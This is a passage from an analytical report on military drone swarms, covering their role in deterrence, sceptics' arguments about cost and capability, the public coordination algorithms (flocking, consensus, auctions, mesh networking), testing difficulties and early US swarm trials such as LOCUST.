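A weapon deters only if the opponent knows about it and believes it will work. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and a government can parade a new missile. But a swarm's ability to cooperate lies mostly in software, and a drone that can divide up targets with its neighbours may look identical to one that cannot. A public test would demonstrate the ability, but it would also let the opponent study the drones' behaviour and radio signals to find ways to disrupt them. Keeping the software secret protects it but leaves the opponent unsure that it exists. Paparo signalled to China that it has something to fear when he referred to "classified capabilities", but he gave it little reason to believe him.

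Pettyjohn and Campbell's version has less of this problem because it relies more on numbers than on cooperation, and stockpiles, factories and exercises are easier to show. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend that Taiwan's defence ministry review its plans for drone warfare and publish an unclassified version, partly to convince China that Taiwan is ready to defend its beaches.

Easton, writing for the US Naval War College, examined how China has received the message so far. In public, a defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who advocated hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell", and military media called the United States a paper tiger. Many Chinese military experts still take the idea seriously and see large numbers of cheap drones as a key to future war. Some also regard hellscape as a ploy to weaken China's resolve and force it into costly reactions. They recommend shipborne lasers,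 better jamming and attacks on American supply lines. Easton judges that Communist Party leaders find the idea unsettling but are probably not convinced that the effort has succeeded.

Paparo himself said in December 2026 that China was growing more confident in its ability to take Taiwan. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) reports that he thought little could deter China's military build-up, but that American investment in "overmatch", or clear superiority, could still deter an attack. As a commander who wants that investment, he has reason to stress the danger, but nothing in his assessment suggests that hellscape has yet persuaded Chinese leaders that an invasion would fail.

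### Deterrence by punishment

A swarm could also deter by threatening terrible damage, even if it could not stop an invasion. Kallenborn, the analyst who compared national swarm programmes, examined this possibility for a US Air Force research centre in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020). He notes that the American government alone has used 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction", so he asks why people treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differently from other weapons. He finds three reasons: how much harm they do, moral objections to them, and the unusual way they injure people.

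Swarms can meet the harm criterion because a government can keep adding drones. Kallenborn's example, a swarm of 10,000 drones that each carry large bombs and missiles, would pass almost any threshold for mass casualties. The usual moral objection to weapons of mass destruction is that they cannot spare civilians. A swarm whose operators choose its targets can spare them, so it does not meet the moral criterion. But Kallenborn judged that an armed swarm that moved and chose targets by itself could not, in the near term, reliably tell a rifle from a rake, or a soldier from a farmer who owned a rifle. Swarms do not meet the last criterion because drones kill with ordinary bullets and explosives.

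Kallenborn concludes that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction, although they meet only two of his three criteria. The moral part of this finding is provisional, because he accepts that better technology might one day let such swarms distinguish soldiers from civilians. He also accepts that the danger is lower where few civilians are present, as is often the case at sea. Under this classification, the Seabed Treaty, which bans placing weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor, might restrict swarms of underwater drones that lie there in wait for ships.

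A strategic deterrent works only if the opponent believes that the threatened damage will happen. Even if a swarm could kill many people, Kallenborn thinks there are too many ways to stop it for the threat to be reliable. Defenders can use guns, lasers, microwaves, jamming, false data or nets, and one inventory listed 537 counter-drone systems on the market. There is little comparable protection against a nuclear explosion. Swarms do have one advantage, because a government can adjust the punishment by sending a handful of drones as a warning or enough to devastate a city.

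Using a swarm to punish a nuclear power would be especially risky. Global Security Review, which otherwise strongly favours swarms, warns that crippling that country's command networks might provoke it to use tactical nuclear weapons. It concludes that swarms add a layer of conventional defence but do not replace a nuclear deterrent.

Kallenborn sees some promise in using swarms to keep an enemy out of an area, provided they can remain a threat for long enough. Small drones' batteries run out quickly, and a mothership that recharged them would be an obvious target. Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan avoids this problem by keeping most of the aerial drones on shore until ships approach. Whether the defence could hold out for a month would then depend more on how many drones are left to launch than on how long each can fly.

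## The argument that swarms change less than is claimed

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, doubts that swarms will soon work well enough to matter in a war between major powers. Most of the alarm about swarms, and much of the hope, assumes that they will. In *Robot Wars*, King (2024) argues that scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do, underestimate how much they depend on other weapons, and wrongly presume that they will favour the attacker. He disputes Altmann and Sauer's article, among other works.

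In Caithness Business' *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare* (2025), he writes that remotely controlled drones have made large manoeuvres at the front in Ukraine almost impossible. His doubts are about the step from those drones to swarms that fight by themselves.

### King's three claims

Remotely controlled drones have spread quickly over the past two decades, and King thinks many scholars simply extend the trend and conclude that autonomous swarms will soon dominate the battlefield. He cites the philosopher David Hume's point that past experience cannot prove what will happen next. The trend is also a poor guide because remotely controlled drones rely on their pilots' judgement, so their spread does not show that software can do the pilot's job.

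According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025) regards AI as good at repetitive tasks and finding patterns, but unable to work out causes, assess context or make ethical judgements. A swarm might need such abilities to distinguish retreating soldiers from those setting an ambush.

Some of King's evidence is out of date. The 2024 article, submitted in March 2023, cites reports from 2014 and 2016 on the difficulties of Google's self-driving cars. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although they use well-mapped roads and no enemy is trying to jam or deceive them. The drones that killed soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 show that software can also pick a target in combat. A single attack by ten drones is consistent with his 2025 statement that true autonomy was "still rare in combat". But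 he also predicted that it would stay rare, and Hume's warning applies to that prediction as much as to the ones King criticises.

Even a swarm that worked would need other forces around it. King draws on the 2008 battle in Sadr City, a district of Baghdad, where American drones found and attacked militia rocket teams alongside helicopters, tanks and infantry. Engineers also built a concrete wall to cut the militia off from its launching sites. The Australian Army Research Centre draws a similar lesson from Ukraine and expects the advantage to go to armies that combine drones with electronic warfare, deception and armoured vehicles.

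Drones also need people. King estimates that Ukraine had about 300,000 frontline combat troops in mid-2025 and Russia about 400,000, and he expects that swarms would still need programmers or operators behind the front. But a weapon that depends on support can still be important, as aircraft carriers transformed naval war even though they rely on escorts and supply ships. This part of King's case counts mainly against forecasts that swarms will win by themselves.

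King supports his claim about attack and defence with the battle of Bakhmut (July 2022 to May 2023). The historian Kaushik Roy explains the reasoning in StrategyPage's *Book Review*. When drones and other sensors can detect every movement, even a small unit can advance only after a long fight to destroy the enemy's surveillance, so both armies move slowly and lose many soldiers. But people flew the drones at Bakhmut, so the battle is only limited evidence of what swarms would do. It also has little bearing on a surprise raid against parked aircraft or ships in harbour, which does not require troops to advance.

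### The price of cooperation

In December 2019 remarks quoted in RUSI's *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?*, Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at RUSI, suggested that armies might hold back from swarms more because of expense than ethics. He said drones that could pick out individuals, communicate and find their way around a city would have "a lot of moving parts".

Bronk and Watling (2024) make this argument in detail in *Mass Precision Strike*, after inspecting drones and interviewing operators in Ukraine. They complain that writers often describe a quadcopter costing about $2,500 and then credit it with abilities that a drone costing less than about $80,000 is unlikely to have. An army could buy about 32 of the simple drones for the price of one with those abilities.

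Cooperation accounts for some of the difference in cost. A single computer on the ground could direct a group of simple drones, but in a war the enemy would find and destroy the control station. Each drone in a military swarm therefore needs its own sensors, a radio that resists jamming, and a computer that can combine its data with data from neighbouring drones. This equipment makes each drone more expensive, though it doesn't require a breakthrough in AI.

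Cooperation can save money too, because drones that share out the targets do not waste warheads on the same one. Bronk and Watling say the question is whether this saving outweighs the smaller number of drones. Suppose, for illustration, there are 12 vehicles to hit and every drone destroys the vehicle it aims at. Twelve drones that divided up the targets would destroy all 12, while 12 that chose at random would destroy about eight on average, because some would pick the same vehicle. But if cooperation doubled the price, the same money would buy 24 simple drones, which would destroy between ten and eleven vehicles on average.

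Now suppose the defenders stop half the drones in either case. The six remaining cooperative drones would destroy six vehicles, and the 12 remaining simple ones about eight. In this example, swarming is worth the money only if it also helps more drones get through or adds little to the price. Bronk and Watling think swarming is most likely to justify its cost when it is used to overwhelm air defences. Even for that task, careful route planning can bring simple drones to a fixed target from several directions at once.

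An army that relied on swarming would also have to keep sending enough drones to form a swarm, and Bronk and Watling conclude that this would probably be uneconomical after the opening night of a campaign. The exception for the opening night makes their argument less reassuring, because a weapon that is worth its price mainly in the opening attack is most useful to whoever attacks first.

The drones would also need constant updating. In mid-2023, a new navigation or control system in Ukraine worked at its best for about two weeks, and within six to 12 weeks the other side had usually learned enough to start jamming or deceiving it across the front. Bronk and Watling therefore want drone units to have their own software developers. Watling told Forces News that "the bit that flies is very easy to make," but the units also need up-to-date maps of radio activity, which require expensive satellites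 to produce well.

Drone prices could rise or fall. RUSI's *How cheap drones are transforming warfare in Ukraine* (2024) cites research by Watling and colleagues suggesting that better defences will make effective drones more expensive. To have a good chance of destroying an armoured vehicle, even a small attack drone needs an infrared sensor for night missions, a better radio, a larger antenna and enough thrust to carry 5 kg of explosive. But Robert Tollast, also at RUSI, wrote in 2026 that the chips, cameras and laser sensors used for autonomous navigation had become cheap enough to use up like ammunition. Parts can get cheaper while each drone needs more of them, so the future cost of a swarm remains uncertain.

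### Loose use of the word "swarm"

Other critics think many of the swarms in the news are not swarms. Drone Wars' *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare*, a briefing from a British group that campaigns against armed drones, says armed forces and manufacturers regularly announce swarm trials in which several operators are just flying several drones at once. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) does little to clear up the confusion, since it defines drone swarms as "large groups of drones working together" without specifying whether the drones or their operators do the coordinating.

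After interviewing at least a hundred specialists, Bates and Quick (2025) reported in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* that they had seen no evidence of true swarming anywhere. They define a true swarm as one in which the drones keep a shared picture of the situation and decide together what to do, so the loss of any one of them does not disable the group. They exclude light shows, a hundred drones controlled by one person, and groups in which the drones follow a leader.

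Some definitions of a drone swarm are stricter than others. Bronk and Watling count any four or more drones that exchange data and coordinate in flight, which could include a group with a leader. Part of the dispute over whether swarms exist is therefore about definitions, and the drones in a test may meet one definition but not another.

Both sets of critics have something at stake. Drone Wars opposes the weapons, while Emma Bates runs a company that sells the kind of software she says is missing. Bates and Quick still expect real swarms to be decisive and think they are within reach. They imagine a battle in which 500 drones following a script face 500 that share out their targets, but they cite no trial in which this happened. Their more concrete complaint is that military officials ask for a "swarm" without specifying how the drones must cooperate, so companies sell them large groups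 of drones under central control.

Swarm projects have fallen short of their announcements before. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, recalls that the US Air Force announced plans in 1998 for a swarm of small loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, but ended the project after a few years and several test flights.

### What follows for stability

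If King is right, a swarm is one more munition, and its effect on stability depends on the other forces involved. A swarm makes striking first more attractive only if it can destroy targets that the attacker's missiles and aircraft cannot. If it only replaces some of those missiles, it adds little to what the attacker gains by striking first.

A defender's drones are also more effective when combined with other weapons. In Pettyjohn and Campbell's analysis, for instance, drones would damage far more Chinese ships alongside cruise missiles than by themselves. On this view, it is too early to conclude either that swarms will make surprise attack tempting or that they can be counted on to stop an invasion.

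One more munition can still upset a military balance. A modest addition to the enemy's arsenal might defeat a country's air defences if they are already near their limit. Bronk and Watling themselves warn that massed drones would inflict crippling losses on an army that could not counter them. King's argument is therefore a reason to examine particular pairs of rivals, some of which may be unstable.

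### Replies to the sceptics

Tollast thinks it would be a "major oversight" to judge swarms by their absence from Ukraine's battlefields. He argues that single-operator control already brings gains, because better software lets one person with little training send groups of vehicles across the battlefield by unpredictable routes. Anyone who looks only at quadcopters over land will also miss the larger drones used in long-range strikes and the small ones that Ukraine has launched from uncrewed boats to destroy costly air defences. Critics once dismissed such tactics because they expected the drones' radio signals to interfere with one another, but software has eased that problem.

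Swarms could save a lot of labour. *Stronger together* (2026) reports that even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a preprogrammed path. Single-operator control would save only some of that work because, as Tollast notes, each operator also depends on drivers, engineers, communications specialists and people who assemble the bombs.

Tollast's reply rebuts the conclusion, drawn from Ukraine, that directing many drones at once has no military value. It is weaker against King's claim about autonomous swarms, because better planning and fewer pilots make a salvo more dangerous without showing that drones can respond to each other in battle. Tollast himself quotes a Ukrainian specialist who calls the combat swarm "the holy grail".

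Johnson's argument about perceptions is harder for the sceptics to answer, because a government can react to a capability before it exists. One of King's own comparisons illustrates this. He compares believers in swarms to the strategic bombing theorists of the 1920s and 1930s, who exaggerated what a new weapon could do by itself. Bombing did not bring the quick collapse that many of them predicted, but fear of it had effects before the war began. During the Munich crisis of 1938, British leaders worried about a devastating air attack on London that the German air force could not yet carry out.

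Expectations about swarms already influence military plans. Britain's Defence Investment Plan promises results from "AI-enabled swarms", which Tollast considers still largely undeveloped. King complained in 2025 that an earlier British defence review had exaggerated what autonomy could do while keeping the regular forces at 136,000 people, although he also blamed long-standing political resistance to a larger army. These examples show that beliefs about swarms affect budgets, but not that a frightened government would attack because of such beliefs.

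### Evidence that could settle the argument

King's claim about capability would be weaker if drones in combat repeatedly divided up targets and covered for lost members under heavy jamming, without operators doing it for them. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that small groups of Ukrainian drones already coordinate automatically under one person's direction. The retired American general David Petraeus expects much more, according to *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*. StrategyPage describes King's book as looking about five years ahead. If such attacks were still rare in 2030, his claim would be stronger, especially if Russia and Ukraine had kept trying to make them work.

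To test King's claim about dependence, analysts would have to compare swarm attacks supported by missiles, artillery and jamming with unsupported attacks. The claim would be wrong if unsupported swarms regularly succeeded against well-defended targets. His claim about attack and defence would be wrong if armies with swarms broke through prepared positions faster, or with fewer losses, than similar armies without them. A single breakthrough would be weak evidence, because new drone systems in Ukraine lost their advantage within weeks.

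Judging whether the ability to swarm is worth its price requires knowing what a drone costs with and without it, and how many targets each type destroys for the same money. Armies seldom publish those figures, and the fighting in Ukraine cannot produce them until either side uses swarms on a larger scale.

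## How drones in a swarm coordinate

The basic methods for coordinating drones come from computer animation and civilian robotics, and most of them have been public for years. For instance, drones searching for a drifting boat can use flocking rules to stay together without colliding, consensus algorithms to pool what they have seen, and auctions to divide up the search area.

### Flocking

In the 1980s, animators who wanted a flock of birds on screen could plot a path for every bird, but this was tedious and the birds tended to fly through each other. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, described an alternative. He gave every simulated bird the same rules and had it steer by what was near it, with no script for the flock and no bird in charge. Roboticists now call the rules separation, alignment and cohesion:

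- Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Alignment: match the speed and direction of nearby birds.
- Cohesion: steer towards the middle of the nearby birds.

Each rule produces a small correction to the drone's speed or direction. The software multiplies each correction by a number, called a gain, that sets the strength of the rule, then adds up the results. It repeats this calculation throughout the flight. Engineers still use the three rules to evaluate swarms. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026), for example, scores groups of tiny quadcopters on all three.

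Reynolds noticed that natural flocks seem to have no maximum size. Schools of herring can stretch for 17 miles, probably because each fish reacts to only a few others. His program compared every bird with every other bird, so doubling the flock roughly quadrupled the computing. Drone software can avoid this by limiting the number of neighbours each drone reacts to. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight of ten drones outdoors near Bordeaux, each reacting to just two neighbours at a time. The drones all flew the same way, like a school of fish, when they were set to align strongly with their neighbours, and milled about in a loose group when the alignment was set low. Going from milling to schooling took about 5 seconds, and going back took about 15.

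Some tasks call for fewer rules. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves out alignment, the rule that each drone matches the average direction of its neighbours. Only one of the five drones was given the destination, and the other four could not identify it. With alignment, the followers would have responded less to a sudden turn by the leader and might have lost it.

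Flocking keeps a group together but does not determine where it searches, so ten flocking drones might all search the same patch of sea. Verdoucq and colleagues acknowledge that such simple rules leave little room for complex goals.

### Consensus

Suppose three drones, A, B and C, each estimate how far the missing boat has drifted along a coast, and their estimates are 2, 5 and 11 km. A and C are too far apart to hear each other, but B can hear both. In a consensus algorithm, each drone repeatedly moves its estimate part of the way towards its neighbours' estimates:

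new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε × Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the drone's own estimate and xⱼ is a neighbour's. The sum covers every neighbour the drone can hear, and ε is a small positive number that sets the step size. With ε = 1/3, the three estimates become 3, 6 and 9 after one round and 4, 6 and 8 after two. They converge on 6, the average of the original three. C's information reaches A through B, although A and C never communicate directly.

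The method fails if the step ε is too large. With ε = 1, for example, two drones with estimates of 4 and 8 would swap numbers at every update and never agree. The drones are guaranteed to reach the average if ε is smaller than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has, messages travel in both directions, and every drone is connected to every other, either directly or through other drones.

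The drones can also agree on a wrong answer. If B's first message never reaches A, the estimates after one round are 2, 6 and 9, and the drones eventually settle on about 5.7 km instead of 6. A faulty drone that kept broadcasting the same number, whatever it received, would gradually pull all the other drones' estimates to that number.

Drones can use the same procedure to agree on something more complicated than a distance. In *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams* (2026), three simulated drones search an area and use consensus to agree on a set of numbers summarising how their paths cover it. They exchange these numbers over the shortest set of links that connects them all, which is two links for three drones. But the simulation checks every pair of drones to prevent collisions. A hundred drones would need only 99 links to stay connected but would form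 4,950 pairs, so in large groups each drone usually checks only those nearby.

### Auctions

Once the drones have a shared estimate, they still have to decide who goes where. Suppose three drones have to search three areas, and these are their travel times in minutes:

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Drone C | 4 | 7 | 6 |

If each drone flies to its nearest area, all three go to area 1 and nobody searches the other two.

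An auction prevents this. Each drone bids its travel time to each area, the lowest bid wins, and the winning drone and its area drop out before the next round. A's bid of 2 minutes for area 1 is the lowest, so A takes that area. C's bid of 6 minutes for area 3 is the lowest of those left, so C takes area 3 and B has to take area 2, which is 8 minutes away. The three trips total 16 minutes.

The best assignment sends A to area 2, B to area 1 and C to area 3, for a total flight time of 13 minutes. The auction did not find this assignment because it handled one bid at a time. A could reach area 1 a minute sooner than B, but giving area 1 to A left B with a long trip to area 2. Swapping the two would have added 2 minutes to A's flight and cut 5 minutes from B's. The last drone would also have reached its area after 6 minutes instead of 8.

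A computer that had every drone's travel times could easily find the best assignment of drones to tasks using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s that avoids trying every combination. An auction is useful when no single computer has all the travel times, because each drone needs only its own times and the best bids so far.

In some robot auctions, one robot acts as auctioneer. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a system in which the auctioneer also monitors whether the winner completes the task, which gives some protection if the winner breaks down. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, showed how a group can do without an auctioneer by combining bidding with consensus. Each drone keeps a list of the best bid it has heard for each area and who made it, and passes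 any changes to its neighbours. In the example, B would first claim area 1, then give it up on hearing of A's lower bid and bid for another area.

That version gives each drone one task. The *consensus-based bundle algorithm*, from the same paper, lets a drone line up several:

1. Each drone builds an ordered list of areas, called a bundle. It tries each available area at every point in its route, adds the one with the best score, and repeats this until the list is full.
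2. Neighbouring drones compare their records of the winning bids.
3. A drone that has lost an area removes it, along with every area it added afterwards, because it worked out those later bids on the assumption that its route would include the lost area.
4. The drones rebuild their lists and compare again until nothing changes.

Choi, Brunet and How proved that, under reasonable assumptions about scoring, their method of assigning tasks always ends with no two drones holding the same task. They also proved a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best possible assignment.

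For this to work, the drones need to agree only on who does what, not on the state of the world. Brunet (2008) stresses this point in *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, the MIT thesis that set out these algorithms for search-and-track missions. If B misjudges the wind and bids 3 minutes for a trip that will take 5, the plan may be worse, but the drones will still agree on it.

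The bundle algorithm is still a standard point of comparison. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) criticises it for treating tasks as independent and proposes that robots bid for groups of neighbouring tasks instead.

### Central control, a leader drone or distributed control

In a centrally controlled group, one computer, usually on the ground, collects data from every drone and sends out instructions. One drone can also lead, while the others follow it or take its orders. Under distributed control, each drone makes its own decisions using its sensors and the information its neighbours send.

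| | Central control | Leader drone | Distributed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Every drone needs a link to the controller, where traffic grows with the size of the group | Drones need links to the leader, but one link to the operator may be enough | Messages can stay between neighbours, but agreement may take several rounds |
| Single point of failure | The controller | The leader, unless another drone can take over | None in the decision-making, though all the drones may depend on one navigation system |
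| Predictability | Highest, because the operator can inspect a single plan | Fairly high while the followers keep up | Lowest, because the outcome can depend on which messages arrive and when |

A central controller with good links would find the 13-minute plan in the example. But *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) argues that central systems need very stable communications and adapt less well to changes. In the simplest kind of central control, all the planning is done before take-off. In an experiment in *Energy-Efficient Multi-Robot Coverage Path Planning of Non-Convex Regions of Interests* (2026), two small commercial drones flew uploaded paths of almost equal length (306 and 309 metres) and covered the area in 78 seconds. If one drone had crashed, the other would not have taken over its half.

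A leader may not need to transmit anything to its followers. The five drones flown by Choi, Ko and colleagues sent no messages, and each follower used lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, to track its neighbours and avoid obstacles. The followers responded to one another, which is collaborative behaviour, but they were not a swarm under a definition that requires drones to exchange information. There were no radio links between the drones to jam. If the leader had been lost, the followers would have kept flying together but without a destination.

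Real systems often mix these arrangements. Verdoucq and colleagues ran a separate controller for each drone, so their decision rule was distributed. But the drones came from a light-show company, and all positions and commands passed through its ground station, making it a single point of failure. How a swarm would cope with losses depends on where the data travels as well as which program makes the decisions.

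### Mesh networks and broken links

Distributed control works best when drones can use a mesh network to reach teammates beyond the range of their own radios. Each drone regularly checks which others are in range. In link-state routing, a common method, the drones share this information, and each one uses the resulting map of the network to choose which drone to pass a message to next. When a link breaks, the drones update the map and send messages by another route, if there is one.

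McManus, Zhang and colleagues built a network of this kind, partly funded by the US Air Force, and describe it in *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (2026). Their software relays video from drone to drone and shows the operator a live map of the links. They tested it on outdoor ranges, where the difficulties included limited power, limited sensing and the logistics of getting the drones into the air. They also note that rotor vibration disturbs the radios and that wind changes the links by pushing hovering drones out of position.

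Relaying uses up capacity because a message that crosses three links needs three transmissions, and other drones sharing that frequency may have to wait. This matters little for a short message giving a drone's position, but a lot for video.

A mesh has no permanent centre, but it can still depend on a single drone. In the consensus example, B is the only connection between A and C, so if B crashes, A and C can no longer combine their estimates. When a larger network splits in two, each half can continue its own auction, and both may send a drone to the same area. The halves can resolve the conflict by comparing bids once they are back in contact, but by then both drones may have searched the area.

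A broken link also makes it hard to tell whether a drone has crashed. If the other drones lose contact with A while it is flying to area 1, they must decide how long to wait before B takes over. B may set off for an area that A is already searching if the wait is too short, but a long wait could leave the area unsearched.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) measured some of these effects in simulation. In the main tests, four robots had to visit ten targets on a grid, using six allocation methods. The simulation dropped messages at random, in bursts, or more often as the robots moved apart. When a message reporting a visit to a target was lost, another robot could make the same trip again.

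No method was best at everything. In tests of planning before the robots set off, a version of the bundle algorithm and two other methods became unreliable as communication got worse. Two methods produced stable plans in every condition. In one, each robot worked out the whole assignment for itself with the Hungarian algorithm, and in the other, each robot predicted what its teammates would do. Robots using one of the unreliable methods still finished the missions slightly faster than those using any other method, because it continually searched for better team plans. But it needed about 1.3 seconds of computing to settle on a plan under perfect communication, compared with 0.005 seconds for the Hungarian method.

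In the simulation, collision-avoidance messages always got through, but on real drones the interference that blocks bids could block these messages too.

### Outdoor experiments and onboard computers

Balázs and colleagues ran one of the largest outdoor tests of distributed control that researchers have described in detail. They flew 100 quadcopters inside a circle with a radius of 125 metres, in two layers 14 metres apart. The drones kept receiving new destinations on the edge of the circle, so their paths constantly crossed. Each drone broadcast its position, speed and destination over Wi-Fi ten times a second and worked out its own route.

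The drones' weak radios helped keep the network from becoming overloaded. Reception began to fade beyond about 80 metres, so each drone mostly heard the neighbours it might hit. Even if every drone had heard all the others, the messages would have totalled only about 100 kilobytes a second. No drones collided. A few times, drones came within 3 metres of each other, which the team had counted as a near miss in simulation, but none came closer than 1.5 metres.

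The drones made their decisions on the Odroid C1+, a small single-board computer. Computers like this let researchers move the decisions from a ground station to the aircraft. Balázs and colleagues say almost any commercially available drone could run their program. Light shows, which don't need onboard decisions, had already put more than 5,000 drones in the air by 2021.

Later experiments often used fewer drones but gave them harder tasks. The 100 quadcopters relied on clear radio and on satellite navigation corrected by a ground station. Choi, Ko and colleagues flew drones indoors and outdoors without either, but used only five. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), four quadcopters flew outdoors with lidar and onboard computers and without any external positioning equipment. They sent their predicted paths to their neighbours and had to avoid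 drones outside the group. The number of drones in an experiment is therefore a poor measure of progress unless one also knows what navigation and communication support they had.

Vision has replaced coordination as the main computing problem. *SwarmNxt* (2026) describes an open-source swarm platform, tested only indoors so far. Six drones flew together in an arena with motion-capture cameras, and four flew among obstacles using their own cameras to judge depth. With these onboard cameras on, the software used 95 per cent of each drone's graphics processor but only 54 per cent of its main processor. The steering calculation, which should take no more than 10 milliseconds, once took 40, but the drones' safety margin covered the resulting error.

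This supports part of Bronk and Watling's argument about the price of swarming. The coordination software can run on a very modest computer, but a drone that must navigate without satellites needs better sensors and a more powerful processor. None of these experiments shows how much a radio that could withstand military jamming would add to the cost.

### Giving a swarm an objective

An operator can't steer fifty drones one by one. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 47 specialists in non-military drones, expects operators to supervise and step in when something unusual happens. In a search, the operator might mark out the area, set a deadline and say which places to avoid. Software would then turn these instructions into tasks, which the drones would divide among themselves.

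The difficult part is translating what the operator wants into a score that the software can calculate. Suppose two areas lie a minute apart, and each is ten minutes from either of two drones. Sending one drone to both areas takes 11 minutes of flying. Sending a drone to each takes 20 minutes of flying in total, but the second area is reached a minute sooner. An instruction to search "efficiently" doesn't specify whether to save battery power or time. Saving that minute may justify the extra nine minutes of flying if the search is for a drowning person, but probably not if it is for an empty boat.

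Butler and colleagues give the example of an order to deliver through the north entrance if the weather is clear and otherwise wait. Current systems need someone to convert this into detailed settings, which don't show the purpose of the order and can stop making sense when conditions change. They also warn that a poorly designed system could overwhelm operators with alerts or give them so little to do that they stop paying attention.

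### Why swarms are hard to test

Testing one drone thoroughly does not reveal how a hundred will behave together, because some behaviour is emergent, meaning it arises from interactions between drones and is not in any one drone's instructions. Reynolds enjoyed the surprises in his simulated flocks, but he also complained that he spent a lot of time trying to get "uncooperative flocks" to move as he intended.

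The number of possible situations grows very quickly as a swarm gets larger. Five drones have ten possible links between them, and since each link can be working or broken, there are 1,024 combinations. Ten drones have 45 links and about 35 trillion combinations, not counting differences in wind, obstacles or the drones' positions.

Simulation helps, but small errors in the model can matter greatly. In the simulations by Verdoucq and colleagues, the drones changed from milling to schooling when the alignment gain was between 0.05 and 0.075, and by 0.1 they were consistently flying in the same direction. With real drones, the change came between 0.1 and 0.2. An engineer who relied on the simulation and chose 0.1 would have put the real swarm at the edge of the range where small disturbances have the greatest effect. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to their simplified model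 of how a drone responds to commands. Wind and radio delays, which the simulation left out, also added noise.

Results from a small swarm may not apply to a larger one. When Verdoucq and colleagues doubled their simulated swarm to 20 drones, they needed about twice the alignment gain to keep it flying in one direction. Balázs and colleagues increased their simulated fleet from 100 drones to 5,000 at the same density. Traffic flowed just as well, but 50 times as many drones had around 270 times as many near misses.

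Mathematical proofs, such as the one for the bundle algorithm, offer some protection, but only while their assumptions hold. Proofs are harder to obtain for behaviour that a neural network has learned, such as how the followers steered in the experiment by Choi, Ko and colleagues. Butler and colleagues warn that a network may stay within its limits throughout training but exceed them in a new situation. If developers keep updating the network, earlier test results may no longer apply.

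Since nobody can test every case, Butler and colleagues recommend checking critical parts separately, monitoring the drones in flight and switching to a safe fallback when something goes wrong. As a fallback, the 100 quadcopters would fly home or land if they detected a serious fault. This is sensible over an open field, but a drone searching far out at sea may have nowhere to land and too little battery to return.

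## United States tests, from Perdix to the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

American military researchers have flown swarms of dozens of drones since 2015, and by 2021 one operator could direct more than 170 air and ground vehicles at once. None of those vehicles was armed. The US military first used an armed swarm against targets on American soil in January 2026, launching four drones. The tests also varied in how much the drones decided for themselves.

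### Getting a swarm into the air

LOCUST, or Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology, was a US Navy programme for launching small drones from tubes in quick succession. The Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015) describes two kinds of test from that spring. In one, a launcher fired Coyotes, small drones that can carry different payloads. In the other, nine drones synchronised their movements and flew in formation without a pilot steering them, though a person monitored them and could take control. The Navy did not report that the nine drones divided up a task or adjusted to the loss of one of the group.

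The Navy next planned to launch 30 Coyote drones from a ship. According to Defense Daily, it would fire them within two minutes in the Gulf of Mexico in late July 2016, after tests with five to ten. Popular Science's *LOCUST Launcher Fires A Swarm Of Navy Drones* describes a launch rate of one drone a second, which is fast enough for that plan, though a quick launch would show only that the launcher worked.

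Launch speed matters because small drones have short-lived batteries. In 2015, the Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 fixed-wing drones at Camp Roberts in California; the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015) gives the date as 27 August. Each drone weighed 2.5 kg and could fly for about 50 minutes. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) reports that launching them all took just over 28 minutes, so all 50 were in the air together for only 9 minutes and 45 seconds. The team prepared 68 aircraft because it expected to need four for every three it wanted to fly.

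Two people directed the flight, one giving the swarm its orders and the other monitoring the aircraft's condition. In earlier experiments with conventional control software, operators had become overloaded with more than five or six drones.

The operators assigned drones to groups and told each group what to do. In the main exercise, the drones collaborated in a simple way. Each drone compared the altitudes broadcast by the others in its group, treated the highest drone as leader and steered to a set position relative to it. The planners had dealt with most of the collision risk in advance by separating the drones into two stacks of 25 and giving each drone its own altitude, 15 metres from the next.

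When one drone began to behave oddly, people removed it from its stack by hand, landed it and launched a spare, so the swarm did not have to make up for the loss. Radio messages between drones in the air and drones waiting on the ground rarely got through, and messages between the two stacks got through less often than messages within them. Chung and colleagues listed consensus and auction methods among their continuing and future research, so the flight is not evidence that 50 drones could divide up a search.

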